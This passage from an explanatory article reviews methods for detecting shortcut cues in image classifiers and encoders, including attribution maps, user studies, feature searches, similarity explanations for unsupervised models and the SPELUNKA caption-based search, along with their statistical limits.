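| Hand X-rays | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both when the network used it and when the network ignored it, and for the dogs the difference between the two cases was tiny or even reversed. An engineer who saw a bright tag on one of these maps therefore could not conclude that the network relied on it. All four methods had difficulty with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

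To simulate an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that the two kinds of network produced for images without the cue. If the maps look alike, they can't reveal the shortcut. For the hand X-rays, three of the methods produced maps with similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. However, an engineer usually has no sound copy of the network to compare it with, and a map of an image without a tag can't highlight a tag.

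This test is hard because the user doesn't suspect the cue and the images don't contain it. Lapuschkin and colleagues faced only the first difficulty. Nobody had suspected the horse tag, but it was in a fifth of the horse photographs, so it appeared on the maps. Test images from the same source as the training images will usually contain the cue too.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge dog classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the model's answer, and influence functions rank the training images by their effect on that answer.

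| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the flawed classifier a median rating below the middle of the scale. The researchers conclude that no method worked for people without a warning. But the explanations did make these people more doubtful of the flawed classifier, though not enough to reject it. Their median rating of it was 3 with any of the methods and 4 without one. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they also rated the normal classifier higher than the flawed one.

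The study did not include LIME or the sorting of maps into groups. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds directly to that study in its subtitle, "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations". It proposes a way to evaluate how well any kind of explanation detects an unknown shortcut, so very different methods can be compared on one scale. Even if an explanation contains enough information to separate flawed networks from sound ones, a person looking at it may still miss the flaw.

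### Looking through the features

People can also examine the features a network has learned, instead of explaining its answers one by one. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) used workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to study ImageNet features. The resulting dataset marks core and spurious visual attributes in a subset of the training images. Nobody has to guess the cue in advance, but a worker has to recognise it and decide whether it belongs to the object. For example, a worker who doesn't know what a tench looks like might have trouble deciding whether the fingers in the image are part of it.

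In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for shortcuts without requiring people to mark pixels. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most, to a network's features. This gave a limited number of components, which they visualised to find those that show something other than the object.

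They confirmed each find by checking that the cue alone was enough to produce the label. The equivalent in the sheep audit is the 40% figure for empty fields. This check rules out the problem that Adebayo and colleagues found, where a map highlights something the network doesn't use. The researchers turned their finds into a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, for measuring how much any ImageNet classifier relies on these cues. They also introduced SpuFix, which reduces this reliance without new labels or retraining.

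The confirmation is strict enough to exclude some real shortcuts. Suppose a classifier answers "sheep" for 96% of sheep in fields, 30% of sheep indoors and only 5% of empty fields. This classifier depends heavily on the field, but the field alone rarely produces the label.

### Why two pictures count as similar

Many image encoders learn without labels, so there may be no answer to explain. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, therefore explained why an encoder represents two pictures as similar. If Φ(x) is the encoder's vector for picture x, the similarity of two pictures is the product

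y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′)

The method works backwards from each term of this sum to the pixels of both pictures, using the same rule as Lapuschkin and colleagues. This links regions of one picture to regions of the other, with stronger links for larger contributions. A person then looks at the strongest links.

One test used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. The researchers combined 2,597 older chest X-rays without COVID-19 from one source with 342 positive and 193 negative X-rays from a newer source. A classifier using PubMedCLIP's features reached 88.6% accuracy, with both labels weighted equally. It labelled all the test images from the older source correctly, but wrongly labelled 40% of the negative images from the newer source as positive. The links showed that PubMedCLIP matched COVID-19 X-rays by the text printed on them.

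The text is a plausible reason for the false alarms, but the evidence is limited. The newer source supplied only 25 negative test images, so 40% of them is only ten images. The researchers also do not report how this classifier performs with the influence of the text removed.

The researchers ran that test on photographs of trucks. The links showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When they added a logo to every test photograph, so that it no longer indicated the type of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the features that responded most to text from an early layer of CLIP, and accuracy was 85.0% even with the logos. A network trained with labels lost only 0.6 points from the logos, and two other encoders trained without labels lost at most 0.3.

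In photographs of fish, the links connected the people holding the fish. When a second test used only photographs containing people, with the classes rebalanced, accuracy fell by 7.5 points for an encoder called Barlow Twins and by 2.0 points for a network trained with labels. Some of the drop may have other causes, because the second test used different photographs from the first.

The researchers also found a cue that people can't easily see. They studied a simple program that detects faulty products by comparing each picture with pictures of good ones. They divided its score among coarse and fine patterns as well as among pixels, and found that it relied on very fine detail all over the picture. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such detail, the program missed 26% of faulty products instead of 4%. Blurring all the pictures first almost removed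 the problem. This kind of search can find some invisible cues, but it found this one only because the researchers chose to separate coarse from fine patterns.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported shortcuts in programs that learn without labels to detect unusual images. Every model in that study used irrelevant evidence in at least some cases. Kauffmann and colleagues' paper, published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), describes its evidence of shortcuts in learning without labels as the first, but the 2020 study preceded it.

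### Comparing the top results with the rest

SpurLens tests only the cues that GPT-4 suggests. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its list of possible cues from the pictures. Its method applies to models like CLIP that rank pictures by how well they match some text, and it needs no labels and no task with right and wrong answers.

The user supplies a collection of pictures, such as faces, and a query, such as "person". One model writes a caption for each picture, and another extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. A program merges terms with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television", and drops any that occur fewer than ten times. The model under study then ranks the pictures by how well they match the query. For each term e, the program compares its share among the top results with its share in the whole collection:

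Δ(e) = share in the top results − share in all pictures

To rule out differences due to chance, the method repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the pictures and keeps the terms whose 95% interval excludes zero. The researchers usually also require a difference of at least 5 points. People are needed only at the end, to decide which associations matter.

For the query "person" on a collection of faces, 20 terms passed this test for at least one of the models. One model, AIMv2, ranked pictures of Asian women, Asian men and smiling people higher than others. The researchers repeated the search on a second collection of faces and compared 15 results, and in 14 the difference had the same direction as before. This is good evidence that the associations don't come from one collection alone, but some were very small in the second. CLIP's bias toward pictures with a shirt, for example,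 fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

The researchers also planted a cue by converting half of a collection of television pictures to black and white, then asked a CLIP model for "expensive". None of the top 20 pictures was black and white, which would happen by chance about once in a million times. The method reported this as the largest difference. When they removed the direction for "black-and-white" from the query's vector, black-and-white pictures appeared among the top results about as often as in the collection, which confirms that the model was responding to the missing colour.

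A test on Waterbirds is less convincing. The method extracted words such as "water" and "forest" from the captions, but this shows only that the captioner mentioned the backgrounds, not that CLIP linked them to the birds.

### Can a biased captioner find a bias?

Parent and colleagues argue that the captions don't have to be accurate. Suppose the captioner mentions a term in a share α of the pictures where it belongs and a share β of those where it doesn't. Then, on average:

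observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

If fences are in 20% of all pictures and 35% of the top results, the true difference is 15 points. With α = 0.70 and β = 0.05, the captions mention fences in 18% of all pictures and 27.75% of the top results. The observed difference is 9.75 points, which is smaller than the true difference but in the same direction.

The formula assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rates in the top results as in the rest. Captioners that mention tables because a picture shows a kitchen violate this assumption. Suppose 30% of the pictures in both groups contain a table, but most of the top results are kitchens. Among pictures without a table, the captioner wrongly mentions one in 20% of the top results, compared with 5% in the whole collection. With α still at 0.70, it mentions tables in 35% of the top results and 24.5% of all pictures, so the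 method would report a link with tables that doesn't exist. The researchers got similar results with three captioners, which is reassuring, but the captioners may share biases.

They also tested whether the terms could predict which pictures would rank in the top 5%. A classifier using 16 terms scored a randomly chosen top picture higher than a randomly chosen other picture 93% of the time on average. The other methods they tried mostly did worse. But a term that means nearly the same as the query can also predict the ranking, so this result doesn't show that the terms are shortcuts.

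### What can still go unnoticed

Each method can find only the kinds of cue that its maps, features or words can express. The table also lists the work that people have to do, and they can miss a cue while doing it.

| Method | What people do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Four-group audit | Choose the cue and sort the pictures | Any cue nobody thought of |
| LIME | Read one explanation at a time | Cues spread over the whole picture, such as a colour tint |
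| Sorting attribution maps | Look at each group and name what it has in common | Cues that are rare or change position |
| Searching a network's features | Judge whether each feature belongs to the object | Features that people misread, and cues that work only in combination |
| Explaining similar pairs | Choose pairs and read the links | Cues that don't appear in the chosen pairs |
| SPELUNKA | Judge which associations matter | Anything the captions leave out, such as JPEG traces |

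Finding sufficient input subsets doesn't require a suspected cue either, but the choice of pixels can itself encode the network's answer. Other methods group a model's mistakes and look for what they have in common. These methods fail when a shortcut correlates perfectly with the label in the data, because relying on it then causes no mistakes to group.

A search that finds nothing should reassure people only a little. Suppose half of all classifiers of some kind have a serious shortcut, and a search finds 60% of these shortcuts and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing in a classifier, the probability that it has a serious shortcut falls from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50), or 29%. In practice nobody knows what share of shortcuts a search finds, because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in a real network. Researchers can estimate that share by planting cues, but this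 tests the search only on cues that somebody has already thought of.
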